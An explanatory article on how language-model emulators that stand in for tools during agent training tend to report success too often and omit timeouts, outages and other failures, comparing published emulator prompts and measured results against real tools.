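# Success bias and missing failures in tool responses written by language models

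## How language models stand in for tools when agents are trained

A language model agent is a large language model connected to other software, called tools, which it uses to carry out tasks such as booking a hotel room or correcting an order. Training an agent takes many practice attempts, and real services are costly, unstable or unsafe to practise on, so developers often have a second language model, called an emulator, write the tools' replies. The emulator guesses what the real tool would return, without running any software or changing any data. Emulators tend to report success more often than the real tools would for the same calls, which is known as success bias, and they seldom write errors, timeouts, empty results or permission denials. An agent trained this way can therefore be released to users with little practice at handling such replies.

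### The agent, the tool call and the reply

An agent works in a loop. It reads the task and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool name and arguments. A program outside the model sends the call to the tool and adds the reply to the conversation. The agent then reads the updated conversation and writes either another call or a final answer.

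Suppose a traveller wants a double room in Lisbon for the nights of 12 and 13 May. The agent calls a search tool, picks a hotel from the results, and calls `create_booking` with the hotel, room type, dates, price and guest's name. The agent will tell the traveller that the booking went through if the tool returns a confirmation, but it may try another hotel if the tool returns a refusal.

An agent booking a hotel room sees only the tool's reply, not the hotel's records. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool call by four things: the action, the reply, and the state of the world before and after the action. It calls a tool atomic if the reply faithfully reports the change between the two states. Many real services are not atomic, because a reply can go missing or arrive late after the action has taken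 effect. An emulator writes a reply to `create_booking` without any hotel records behind it, so the reply can't be true or false unless the developer supplies some stored state.

### Two kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict, token by token, what an agent wrote in recorded attempts at tasks. Developers commonly leave the tool replies out of what the model has to predict, but the replies remain in its input, so the model learns to respond to them as the agent did. If every `create_booking` call in the records ended in a confirmation, the records contain no example of what to do after a timeout.

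In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts. One complete attempt is a rollout. A program or another language model scores it, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely. Many tool-use projects rely on group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The older method it replaced there trains an additional model, about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by running the same task several times and scoring each rollout against the group's average:

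advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 rollouts of the booking task succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of what the agent wrote in the successful rollouts and lowers it for the failed ones, but limits how much a single update can gain from changing the model. *SmartSnap* (2025) applies the same formula to whole attempts by an agent. If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the comparison. According to *RePO* (2025), this happens mostly when a task is far too easy or far too hard.

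Developers often use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in sequence. In *Adaptive Tool Generation with Models as Tools and Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a model on complete simulated attempts to teach it the form of a good attempt, then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to improve its strategy. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported that a small model with 4 billion parameters completed 22% of the tasks on ToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, before either stage, 32% after fine-tuning and 50% after reinforcement learning.

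### Why developers replace the real service, and what the emulator reads

Reinforcement learning for *ParaAgent* made two passes through 16,384 tasks, with eight rollouts per task in each pass, for a total of about 262,000 attempts. On a live hotel service, every successful `create_booking` call would reserve a room and might charge a card. The service would also throttle the training run. According to *Common error responses* in Expedia Group's booking API documentation, a partner who exceeds the rate limit should wait at least five minutes before trying again. Yue and colleagues cite cost, instability and privacy risks as their reasons for avoiding live services.

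Developers can instead build an executable tool, which replies by running code on stored data. One example is a small database of hotels with a working `create_booking` function. The code and data determine the correct reply, so researchers also use executable tools as the reference when they check an emulator. Custom tools require expert work, which *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) gives as a reason to simulate them, though it also lists several recent systems that generate the code and databases automatically.

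An emulator needs far less preparation. It reads the tool's description, the call and usually the conversation so far. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) describe their Simia system, which adds a reply format and a recorded attempt for reference. Some developers prompt a general-purpose model to act as the emulator, as in the benchmark StableToolBench, while others train a model for it. *GTM* (2025) presents a single trained simulator meant to imitate many tools, and Yue and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on about 242,000 pairs of requests and replies collected from real services.

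When a language model emulates a tool such as a hotel booking system, it matters a good deal whether it also has stored data to work from. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an emulator that has only the conversation with one that also receives the stored data and the tool's code. With only the conversation, the emulator has to infer how many double rooms remain on 12 May, or invent a number if the conversation doesn't provide enough information. It can also lose track of a change it reported earlier, so that a room the agent booked at the start is listed as free ten calls later. With the data and the code, the emulator only has to work out what the code would do.

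### What a real booking service can return

Documentation for live services gives a fair idea of what an agent will meet outside training. The replies below are all plausible answers to the same `create_booking` call.

| Reply | Class | State of the booking | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation with a booking number | Success | Exists as requested | Tell the traveller |
| Room no longer available | Call error | Normally none | Offer another room or hotel |
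| Permission denied | Call error | None | Report the problem |
| Timeout | Service fault | May or may not exist | Look the booking up before trying again |
| Confirmation for 13 and 14 May | Silent failure | Exists for the wrong nights | Compare the dates with the request, then correct them |

A **call error** comes from the call itself or from what it refers to, such as a bad argument, a missing record, or a lack of permission. Even a careful call can fail this way. Hotel prices change constantly, and Expedia Group returns a price mismatch when the amount in the booking request no longer equals the current price. The agent then has to fetch the new price before it books. The error also has to reach the agent in a form it can read. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. According to its *Errors* documentation, the model receives tool errors as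 ordinary results but never receives protocol errors. A proposal within the project would therefore turn every invalid argument into a tool error, so that an agent that requests a flight on a past date can find out what was wrong and fix it.

A **service fault**, such as an outage, timeout or rate limit, can make even a correct call fail. Google Cloud's *Bigtable Status Codes*, written for a database service, makes nearly the same distinction, between "user error", which covers invalid arguments, missing records and denied permissions, and "system error", which covers missed deadlines and unavailable services, but it counts exhausted quotas as user error. For an agent, a rate limit is much more like an outage, since the same call may well work later. Booking.com's developer page *about errors* recommends retrying after both rate limits and server errors, with growing delays, and advises against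 retrying after other client-side errors.

After a timeout, an agent cannot tell from the reply whether the operation happened. gRPC, a common system for calls between programs, may return an error for a missed deadline even if the operation completed, according to its *Status Codes* reference. Expedia Group warns partners that after a lost connection or a server error, the traveller's booking may still have gone through, including payment. It advises them to look up the booking using the reference they sent with the original request. Most bookings settle within 13 to 30 seconds, but some need up to five minutes, and if a lookup in the first 90 seconds finds nothing, the partner should look again. An agent that repeats the call without checking risks reserving two rooms. Mansoor and colleagues recommend checking first, then sending any retry with an idempotency key, a label that lets the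 server recognise a repeated request and act on it only once. Google's *CreateBooking Ready* requirements oblige booking partners to handle retries without creating duplicates, but an agent cannot count on every service to do so.

A retry can help only if the failure is transient rather than persistent. In the test suite from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry succeeds half the time after a timeout and never after a permission denial.

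A **silent failure** looks like success but is wrong, incomplete or without effect. The confirmation for the wrong nights is one example. Another is what Mansoor and colleagues call partial success, where a service reports full success after making only some of the requested changes. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, sort faults by how visible they are to the agent, separating timeouts, error messages and permission denials from replies that are stale, contradictory, off topic or silently empty. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) defines a silent failure slightly differently, as a wrong or stale result that goes undetected. Under that definition, the confirmation for the wrong nights stops being a silent failure once a check catches it. Classifying a reply by how it looks when it arrives is more useful here, because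 that is what an emulator would have to write.

**Empty results** don't fit neatly into any of these classes. If an agent searches for double rooms on 12 May and the hotel is full, an empty list is the correct answer. But the search service may return the same empty list because it has lost its connection to the hotel, which is a silent failure. Mazumder and Lia inject faulty empty replies, and an agent passes their test if it treats the reply as missing data rather than concluding that nothing exists. Explicit messages can be ambiguous too. Expedia Group notes that a "sold out" error may appear when the connection to a supplier has degraded, in which case Expedia doesn't know the true availability.

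### Two defects that are easy to confuse

An emulator given the same `create_booking` call typically writes a confirmation with a confirmed status, a plausible booking number, and the hotel, dates and guest name exactly as the agent sent them. Almost everything in such a reply can be copied from the call.

The emulator may accept calls that the real tool would reject. For example, an agent might request a check-out date before the check-in date, or a room type that the hotel does not have, and still receive a confirmation. A researcher can expose such a mistake by sending the same call to an executable tool with the same stored data and comparing the replies.

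The emulator may also never produce the errors that real services sometimes return for correct calls. Expedia Group tells its partners to expect up to 5–6% of booking calls to fail with a server error over a day or a week. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 correct booking calls could get 50 to 60 server errors from the live service, but it would get none from an emulator that always confirms the booking. No single confirmation is a mistake, because any correct call could well have succeeded. The defect appears only in the overall failure rate, so measuring it takes many calls and some knowledge of how often the real service fails.

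In the simulator that Yue and colleagues built for *ParaAgent*, a layer of fixed rules checks that the tool exists and that the required arguments are present and in the right form, and rejects the call if they are not. The same layer separately injects rate limits and network failures. The language model answers only the valid calls. These rules would catch a hotel booking with no check-in date, but not a booking for a double room when someone else took the last one an hour ago, because that call is well formed. To reject it for the right reason, the simulator needs a record of which rooms are free.

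Executable tools do much to correct success bias but little to supply missing failures such as timeouts. A local hotel database will reject a second booking for the same room if its code checks availability, but it has no connection to a remote supplier that could fail and no traffic from other customers to slow it down. The test suite in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* shows the same difference. Its file tools run on a real operating system, which produces permission errors without intervention, but its timeouts require fault injection, which means deliberately replacing or altering a tool's reply to produce a chosen failure.

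## What published emulator prompts ask for

Many research groups print their emulator's prompt in an appendix, so anyone can check which failures they asked for. Some forbid all failures, several ask for an error message only when the call itself is faulty, and others leave the matter to the model. Few ask for timeouts or outages.

A prompt shows what the developers asked for, but the model's output may differ. The model may return an error that nobody requested or ignore a request for one, and the example replies in the prompt may influence it more than the instructions do. The code around the emulator also determines which calls the emulator answers and which replies reach the agent.

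### StableToolBench: an emulator that covers for broken services

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) contains the plainest request for success. Guo and colleagues wanted to fix the older ToolBench, whose scores had become hard to reproduce. In ToolBench, agents called thousands of live services through an online marketplace. On one group of tasks, ToolLLaMA, a model trained for tool use, originally had a reported pass rate of 57%, but Guo and colleagues got 34% when they repeated the test.

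To see what had changed, they had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to ToolBench's 16,464 APIs (each a function that a service offers to other programs) and sorted the replies by keyword.

| Outcome | APIs | Share of all APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Unavailable | 8,095 | 49.2% |
| – parsing error | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| – no connection | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| – changed parameters | 591 | 3.6% |
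| – not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| – other | 248 | 1.5% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4% |

These figures make live services look worse than they were. The parsing errors, about half of the unavailable cases, came from mistakes in how the benchmark processed the API documentation, which Guo and colleagues later fixed. Without these parsing errors, about 60% of the APIs worked. The "no connection" row comes closest to service faults, since its keywords include timeouts and rate limits. But ToolBench was ageing, and some of its APIs had expired. The survey does not separate brief outages from permanent closures, so it gives no failure rate for maintained services.

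Guo and colleagues then placed a server of their own between the agent and the live services. It handles each call in a fixed order:

1. It looks for the same call, with the same arguments, in a cache of stored replies, and returns the stored reply if it finds one.
2. If the cache has no match, it calls the real API and returns the reply if the call succeeds.
3. If the real API is unavailable, GPT-4 Turbo writes the reply, using the API's documentation and up to five stored replies from real calls as examples.

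The emulator replies when a live service would have shown the agent a failure. The server saves each new reply in the cache, whether real or emulated, and checks the cache first on later calls, so an identical call gets the emulated answer even after the outage ends.

Guo and colleagues' prompt gives the emulator a form with two fields, one for an error and one for the response. The error field "should remain empty", and the response should contain 100 to 200 words of rich and practical content. If the real examples are mostly error messages, they tell the model to use its own judgment to write a relevant reply and to ignore any example that is null or ineffective. If a hotel service had answered every recorded search with an outage message, an emulator following these instructions would still produce a list of rooms. An empty list would also break the instructions, even when the hotel was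 full.

The stored examples also favour success. Guo and colleagues used the keywords from their survey to remove cached replies that indicated connection problems, missing APIs, parameter or parsing errors, or refused authorisation. They report that this cut the cache from 352,630 records to 164,980. The three sources listed for the larger number add up to only 319,854, but on either count the filter removed about half of the records. Error messages that matched none of the keywords stayed in, and Guo and colleagues say they kept some exceptions for realism. One of the keywords is "not available", so as written the filter would also discard a hotel's correct answer that a double room is not available on 12 May.

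The choice of tasks also removed some opportunities for failure. Three language models judged which of ToolBench's 1,100 test tasks were solvable, and 765 remained. The models were instructed to reject any task in which the user supplies invalid information, such as a bad email address. An agent working on such a task would probably have received an error from a tool call and had to go back to the user.

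#### The outage test

Guo and colleagues compared their server with the original ToolBench by switching off working tools. On the original, a call to a switched-off tool returned a stock message that the API had given no useful information, and scores fell considerably as more tools were switched off. On the new server, they tested four GPT models, each with two methods of planning its calls. With half of the sampled tools off, all eight scores stayed within two points of their values with every tool on. GPT-4 with the more thorough planning method, for example, scored 69.7 with all tools on and 69.9 with half of them off.

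The scores stayed flat because the server sent every call to a switched-off tool to the emulator. The agents never saw an outage, so the test doesn't measure how they would have handled one. It does confirm that the server hides outages well, which was its purpose.

#### The comparison with real replies

Guo and colleagues tested whether the emulated replies were believable by sampling 70 available real APIs and giving three people pairs of replies to the same calls, one real and one emulated. The annotators chose which reply looked more realistic overall, which followed the documented format better and which served the request better. They had trouble telling the two apart. They often called a tie, and otherwise tended to pick the emulated reply as more realistic. In a separate check of 50 emulated replies against the documentation, a human evaluator found 90% reasonable and 6% unreasonable,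 and was unsure about the rest.

This comparison is decent evidence that GPT-4 Turbo could imitate what a successful reply looks like, but it can't reveal success bias. All 70 APIs were working when the sample was drawn, so an emulator that never reports an outage wasn't penalized. An invented booking number also looks as convincing as a real one. Guo and colleagues openly accept invented values. When an agent asks for today's weather, they want a reasonable temperature, not necessarily the true one.

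#### Why a benchmark might want this

Guo and colleagues wanted a stable benchmark that measures how well an agent uses tools, with as little influence as possible from whether the tools are up. Benchmarks are meant to compare models over time, and two scores obtained six months apart mean little if a third of the services closed in between. The design is sensible for that purpose, but it becomes a problem when a developer trains an agent on such replies or uses the score to predict how the agent will do on live services.

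*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), a later paper from the same project, reports that replies from prompted emulators differ significantly from those of real APIs. It replaces the prompted model with one trained on recorded requests and replies from more than 7,000 APIs.

### Errors for faulty calls only

Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023) asked an emulator for errors in *ToolAlpaca*, a year before StableToolBench. They used ChatGPT to play both the user and the tools, and another model, GPT-3.5, to play the agent, and recorded 3,938 examples of tool use for fine-tuning smaller models. The prompt for the tools first tells the model to check the request against the API's specification. It later asks for "appropriate error responses" in edge cases, without defining an edge case. Every reply starts with a status code, the standard number web services use to signal success or failure, so the emulator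 has a place to report an error.

Under the same prompt, the emulator should return at least three samples whenever a request sets no limit on length. The aim was presumably to keep the data rich, but the rule makes an empty result unlikely, so a search for hotels in a town that has none would return three hotels.

Tang and colleagues say that their recordings adequately reflect the errors of real tool use, and they name invalid actions, parsing errors and incorrect parameters, all of which the agent causes. They don't list timeouts, outages or rate limits. The recordings also leave little room for recovery, because the average example has 1.66 steps and the team discarded those with more than five.

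The larger of the two fine-tuned models got 70% of tasks right with emulated tools and 61% with real APIs. GPT-3.5, without that fine-tuning, got 75% and 73%. Unfamiliar failures could explain part of the fine-tuned model's larger drop, but the tasks for the real APIs were different, so we can't tell from this comparison whether they did.

*ToolMind Technical Report* (2025), which describes a large training dataset for tool use, uses an emulator prompt that nearly rules out service faults. The prompt describes the emulator as a high-performance computer system that can execute any function and "operate without errors". The model should still return an error message if the call is invalid, for instance because the function name is wrong or an argument is missing. *SynthTools* (2025) also has its emulator reject invalid calls with an error message and write realistic output for valid ones.

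#### A free emulator with 8 billion parameters

The most detailed instructions of this sort come from *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, which presents a training system named TRUSTEE. A free model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, invents the tasks, plays the user, answers the tool calls and scores the agent's work. Its prompt for tool calls sets out five checks:

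- whether the call is in a readable format
- whether the tool exists
- whether the required arguments are present
- whether the arguments have the right type
- whether their values are realistic and fit the context.

The emulator should return an error message when a call fails a check, and the prompt includes four sample messages: for a malformed call, an unknown tool, a missing argument and an argument of the wrong type. When a call passes, the emulator should write realistic output with concrete details. The prompt doesn't include any service faults. It doesn't name permission denials or missing records either, although an emulator might catch some of them under the last check.

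Other parts of TRUSTEE are also designed for tools that work. It makes the tasks harder as the agent improves by adding tools and turns, making the simulated user vaguer and less expert, shortening the agent's instructions and tightening the scoring, but it has no setting that makes the tools less reliable. At the stricter levels, the scoring model also checks for redundant calls. A repeated call is usually redundant when there are no outages, but it may be the right response to a timeout.

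TRUSTEE argues that an emulator need not reproduce the real world. If an agent asks for the weather in Seattle, it matters little whether the emulated reply of light rain and 52 °F is true, as long as the agent chooses the right tool, passes the right city and date, reads the reply correctly and answers consistently. This argument is persuasive for the values inside a successful reply, because the agent should do the same thing with 52 °F as with 60 °F. It doesn't apply to whether the call succeeds, because an agent should respond differently to a timeout than to a temperature.

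Training in this environment helped. The developers trained three agents and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a general test of tool calls, and on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

| Test | Qwen3-8B-Base, before → after | Qwen3-4B, before → after | Qwen3-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn, non-live | 8.4 → 83.9 | 87.8 → 89.0 | 87.8 → 89.7 |
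| BFCL, single-turn, live | 4.7 → 72.5 | 82.2 → 81.4 | 80.3 → 82.2 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 0.0 → 7.9 | 32.1 → 35.6 | 39.9 → 46.4 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 26.0 → 32.0 | 22.0 → 22.0 | 24.0 → 26.0 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 4.4 → 5.3 | 27.2 → 28.1 | 43.0 → 45.6 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 1.8 → 6.1 | 9.7 → 16.7 | 15.8 → 17.5 |

Only the base model made large gains. It had no earlier training as an assistant and could barely produce a usable call at the start, so much of its improvement may come from learning the required format. The other two agents could already call tools, and their gains were small, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals before and after training. Still, Qwen3-8B improved on all six tests with an emulator no stronger than itself, so agents can evidently learn useful skills from an emulator without service faults. None of the six tests gives a separate score for tasks in which a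 tool fails, so the results don't show whether the agents also learned to expect success.

A bigger emulator did not clearly improve results. When the developers replaced the 8-billion-parameter emulator with a 397-billion-parameter one, the Qwen3-8B agent did worse on all three BFCL tests, although they note that compression may have hurt the larger emulator. They also had another model rate the simulation from 1 to 5, and the tool replies got the lowest of the six ratings, 3.77.

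### Prompts that leave failure to the model

*GroupTravelBench* (2026) tests agents on planning trips for several people. Its tool emulator's instructions cover format, consistency with real example calls, and fit with the tool's business logic. Since hotels sometimes turn guests away, a model could interpret the business logic instruction as allowing it to report that a hotel is full. But the prompt also requires several reasonable entries whenever the result is a list, which makes a search for rooms more likely to succeed.

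*PhGPO* (Li, Cai et al., 2026) trains agents to reuse tool sequences that worked in earlier attempts. The paper describes its emulator's prompt but doesn't print it. The emulator, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, reads the task, the recent calls, the tool's description and the arguments, and returns a short, plausible response that resembles a real tool's output. As described, the prompt doesn't ask for failures, but it allows them, because an error message can be plausible.

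The reward rules do mention errors and timeouts. A step gains 0.5 points if the emulated call runs without either and loses 0.5 otherwise. The agent can learn from that penalty when its call was badly formed, but a timeout penalizes it for a fault that a correct call could not have prevented. A retry would be penalized more, because the score that decides how strongly to reinforce a sequence of tools compares it with a reference sequence position by position, and one repeated call shifts every later step out of place.

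If the emulator's language model is unavailable, the program can draw a reply from a pool of prepared outputs or, as a last resort, use a default template. The agent therefore receives an ordinary reply even during a real outage in the training system. Li and colleagues also use simulated tools for evaluation, so their test scores would not reveal an agent's trouble with failures that the emulator never writes.

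*Gecko* (2026) requires the emulator to invent realistic values instead of returning an error when a search is for data missing from the stored state.

### Prompts that mention service faults

*CRITICTOOL* (2025) is a benchmark of how well models notice and correct errors in tool use. Its emulator prompt closely resembles StableToolBench's, including the two-field format, but lets the model fill in the error field. The prompt mentions invalid parameters, authentication problems and server errors as reasons a call can fail.

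However, its instructions conflict. The model should report any errors in the input, yet also write a reply that reflects the API's intended function even if the parameters are incorrect. The prompt allows faults outside the call only if the user explicitly asks for a failed reply and most of the examples show errors despite valid parameters. The emulator then picks a kind of error at random and words it to suit the API. Otherwise, a correct call should succeed here too.

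Even a prompt that asks only for error messages can omit service faults. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) uses a language model to write error messages for calls already found to be wrong, and every error category in the prompt is a mistake in the call.

The table below sets the main prompts side by side. The PhGPO row rests on its developers' description.

| Prompt | Call errors | Service faults | Empty results |
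|---|---|---|---|
| ToolAlpaca, by Tang and colleagues | Requested for edge cases | Not named | Discouraged: at least three samples if no limit is set |
| StableToolBench, by Guo and colleagues | Excluded: error field stays empty | Excluded: error field stays empty | Excluded: reply must have practical content |
| *CRITICTOOL* | Requested, with conflicting instructions | Server errors, on request only | Not named |
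| *ToolMind Technical Report* | Requested for invalid calls | Excluded: system runs without errors | Not named |
| *GroupTravelBench* | Not named | Not named | Discouraged: several entries per list |
| TRUSTEE, in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* | Requested, with five checks | Not named | Not named |
| PhGPO, by Li and colleagues | Not named in the prompt, penalised in the reward | Timeouts penalised in the reward only | Not named |

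Only the CRITICTOOL prompt among the seven mentions authentication, which is the closest any of them comes to a permission denial, and none asks for a silent failure. Seven prompts are too few to show how common each approach is, and there is no trend over time among them, since the 2023 prompt asks for more kinds of failure than the one from 2024. Developers can also handle service faults outside the prompt, as in ParaAgent's simulator. In that case, readers can't tell from a prompt that never mentions an outage whether the agent will meet one.

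## Emulated responses measured against working tools

Several groups have compared emulated replies with those of working tools, and their results are less one-sided than the published prompts suggest. Emulators accept some calls that the real tool rejects, but in two of the tests they rejected valid calls more often than they accepted bad ones. The emulator's input and training data seem to matter more than the model's capability.

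### How often tool calls fail

A log of errors from working tools gives a rough idea of how often a faithful emulator should return errors. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on nine public benchmarks and recorded every tool reply to collect realistic failures to inject during training. The tools included MCP servers, web APIs, search systems and file tools. Of 177,700 replies, 24,510 (13.8%) were errors. A language model then sorted the errors into eight families by their wording. The last column below applies the distinction between call errors and service faults to those families.

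| Family | Share of errors | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Server or gateway unavailable | 33.6% | Service fault |
| Authentication or permission | 17.9% | Call error |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Service fault |
| Missing resource | 10.5% | Call error |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | Call error |
| General execution failure | 8.3% | Unclear |
| Rate limit | 4.5% | Service fault |
| Network connection | 0.3% | Service fault |

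Service faults make up about 53% of the errors in the log, or roughly 7 of every 100 replies. The second figure is approximate because one reply can count towards several error families. Expedia Group gives its partners a slightly lower figure, saying that 5–6% of booking calls may fail with a server error. An emulator that caught every bad argument and missing record but never produced an outage or a timeout would leave out about half of the errors in this log.

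The log comes from benchmarks, not customer traffic, so 13.8% is only a rough guide. A benchmark's servers may be more or less reliable than a commercial booking service, and a careless agent makes more bad calls than a careful one. The log also leaves out silent failures, such as a confirmation for the wrong nights, because they contain no error message to count.

### With the tool's code and data in view

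The benchmark *EnvSimBench* tests emulators under the best possible conditions. Liu and colleagues collected 400 tool calls from 167 small executable environments. For each one, a language model reads the call, the tool's code, and the stored data as it was before the call. It must then write the tool's reply and list every change to the data.

Two scores measure the result. **Feedback match** is the share of replies that match the real reply character for character. **Configuration match** is the share of calls after which the data stored by the model match the real data. For example, after a successful `create_booking` call, the emulator should return the exact confirmation, add a booking record and reduce the number of free rooms. If the booking is refused, it should return the exact refusal and leave the data unchanged.

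Only 20 of the 400 calls fail. Six of the seven models tested reproduced 80% to 95% of those failure messages. The seventh, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reproduced 15%, mainly because of formatting. Where the tool returned a record with a success flag set to false and the message "Security not found", the model returned only the message. It also made at least one real mistake, returning a message that a workout had been scheduled when the call had failed.

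All seven models left the data unchanged after all 20 failures. That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because many models also listed no changes when they should have listed several. On successful calls that required five changes, no model got more than 4% of the updates completely right. This measure even counts the invented workout as correct, because the model changed nothing, although it also reported success and its reply would be a silent failure in a real training run.

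The feedback scores are more informative, although each of the 20 samples moves a score by five points. They suggest that a language model can usually predict a failure when it can read the rule that causes it and the data the rule applies to. Much of the success bias in emulators may therefore come from missing information and from prompts that discourage errors, rather than from an inability to predict failure. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues always supplied the code and the data and did not measure how much worse the same models would do without them.

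#### A correct reply with the wrong data behind it

The models did much worse at tracking what a successful call changes. Across the 300 calls that changed the data, configuration match ranged from 10% to 23%, while five of the seven models matched at least 64% of the replies. Some of the missed updates were impossible to get right because they included the exact time the code ran. Such values appeared in about a quarter of the failed updates with three or more changes.

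An agent can't see such a mistake when it happens. For four of the models, at least half of the wrong updates with three or more changes came with a fully correct reply. But an emulator that fails to record a booking may later let the same room be booked again, so these mistakes could produce success bias over a long task, even in an emulator that predicts single failures well. *EnvSimBench* doesn't measure this because it supplies the correct data before every call.

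#### Invented refusals

Liu and colleagues also describe emulated responses that rejected valid calls. In one case, the real tool added three wildlife observations to a database, but the replies from four of the six models listed rejected them. DeepSeek-V3.2 treated the observations as duplicates made within a minute of each other, though their timestamps were more than eleven days apart. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 marked ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. The tool's code contained no rule that would justify either kind of rejection.

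In another case, the stored data listed a task as in progress, and the call was meant to mark it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered that the task was already complete, Gemini 3.1 Pro that another task had to come first, and MiniMax-M2.7 that the task did not exist. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek relied on its general knowledge of task-management software instead of the stored data. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often models invent refusals.

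### Checking the call before answering it

Some emulators check whether a call is valid before writing any output. In *Gecko*, fixed rules check that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right names, types and ranges. A helper language model then checks whether the values make sense. For example, if a stock-price tool requires a ticker symbol such as AAPL and the call contains "Apple Inc.", the fixed rules accept the value because it is text, and only the helper model can catch the error.

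On single calls from BFCL, the rules caught every formal error. As the helper, GPT-4o caught 71% of the errors of meaning, the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano caught 69%, and Qwen-2.5-7B caught 63%. None of the three setups rejected a correct call. Any faulty call the helper misses goes on to the part of the emulator that writes ordinary output, so about a third of the errors of meaning would have ended in an apparent success. A stronger helper reduced that share only slightly.

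*Gecko* also tests whether emulated replies make a failed attempt look successful. GPT-4o produced solutions to multi-turn BFCL tasks, and the benchmark's own checker marked each one as right or wrong. A language model then judged each solution twice, once with replies from the real tools and once with emulated replies. It recognised 87.5% of the failed solutions in both cases, so emulation did not lead it to accept more failures. It recognised fewer of the successful solutions with emulated replies (91.3%) than with real ones (96.7%). However, the judge also read the task and the agent's calls, so it may have spotted many of the failed solutions without relying on the replies.

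For τ²-bench, Gecko emulated only the tools that change something. The agent's calls to look up flights or reservations went to the benchmark's real database. Otherwise Gecko would have had to make up the hidden records.

#### Four kinds of test call

*SynthTools* splits the work in much the same way. Code checks the format of the call, a language model checks the tool's other rules, and only a call that passes both checks gets ordinary output. The emulator also reads some stored facts about the task, so a flight-booking tool can reply that no seats are left. Its developers tested it on four kinds of call:

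- calls with a formal error, such as a missing argument
- well-formed calls that break one of the tool's rules or contradict the stored facts, for instance by naming a customer who doesn't exist
- valid calls about something the stored facts don't cover
- valid calls whose correct answer is among the stored facts.

People checked 200 replies to the first three kinds of call and found 94% of them correct. A program checked 498 replies to the last kind and found 98% correct. In a larger test, checked by a language model, the emulator correctly handled 95.9% of the formal errors, 83.6% of the broken rules, and 82.5% of the valid calls that the stored facts didn't cover.

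Most of the mistakes in the larger test were the opposite of success bias. In 58.3% of them, the emulator returned an error for a valid call. In another 31.5%, it got the status right but the content wrong. It reported success for a faulty call in only 10.0%. Since about 14% of all replies in the test were mistakes, these false successes made up roughly 1.4% of all replies.

The design of the tools may explain this pattern. *SynthTools* generates its tools from scratch, and each tool's description lists its error messages, such as the six for a tool that calculates the price of a stock option. The emulator's input therefore includes possible failures with every call, whereas the StableToolBench prompt includes an instruction to leave the error field empty. The developers regard the pattern as favourable because the system can regenerate a reply after a false rejection, while a false success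 would enter the training data unnoticed. They also removed the tools that the emulator handled worst, which reduced the collection from 85,447 to 73,883.

In a separate test against working code, the developers sent 161 calls to 20 tools from the benchmark ACEBench, and the emulator's reply agreed with the real one 151 times. Most disagreements came from the order of a tool's checks, such as whether it checks the user's login before or after the arguments. None of the four kinds of test call involves a service fault, so these high scores apply only to call errors.

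### The nearest thing to a direct count

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting how often a simulator and the real tool disagree, and in which direction. They used 50 recorded calls, half successful and half failed, to the 14 tools of Lark, an office suite with chat and calendars. Before each simulated call, they rebuilt the data as it was at the time of the real call, so that a simulator would not fail merely because a user or a calendar was missing.

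They compared two simulators, one based only on the tools' documentation and the other also on recorded calls to the live service. For the recordings, people wrote valid calls, and a language model altered them to provoke errors by using the wrong type of value, leaving out a required field, exceeding a limit, or combining contradictory arguments. A language model then turned the recorded behaviour into Python code, so the second simulator is an executable tool rather than an emulator.

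| Real outcome | Documentation only: success | Documentation only: error | With recorded calls: success | With recorded calls: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 successes | 12 | 13 | 23 | 2 |
| 25 failures | 8 | 17 | 1 | 24 |

The simulator built from documentation accepted 8 of the 25 calls that the real tools had rejected, the mistake expected from success bias. But it also rejected 13 of the 25 calls that had succeeded. Overall it reported 20 successes, compared with 25 from the real tools, so it was biased towards errors on these calls. Wang and colleagues attribute this to constraints that the simulator made up. If it misjudged calls at the same rates on a set with the Agent-Reflex log's 13.8% error rate, it would return an error more than half of the time.

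Fifty calls to one company's tools can't show which bias is more common. The test does show that matching the overall error rate is not enough, because a simulator can return plenty of errors and still put many of them on the wrong calls. The documentation-only simulator also returned generic error templates where the real service returned specific codes and messages. An agent that receives a code for an unknown calendar can look up the right one, but a generic message gives it little information about what to fix.

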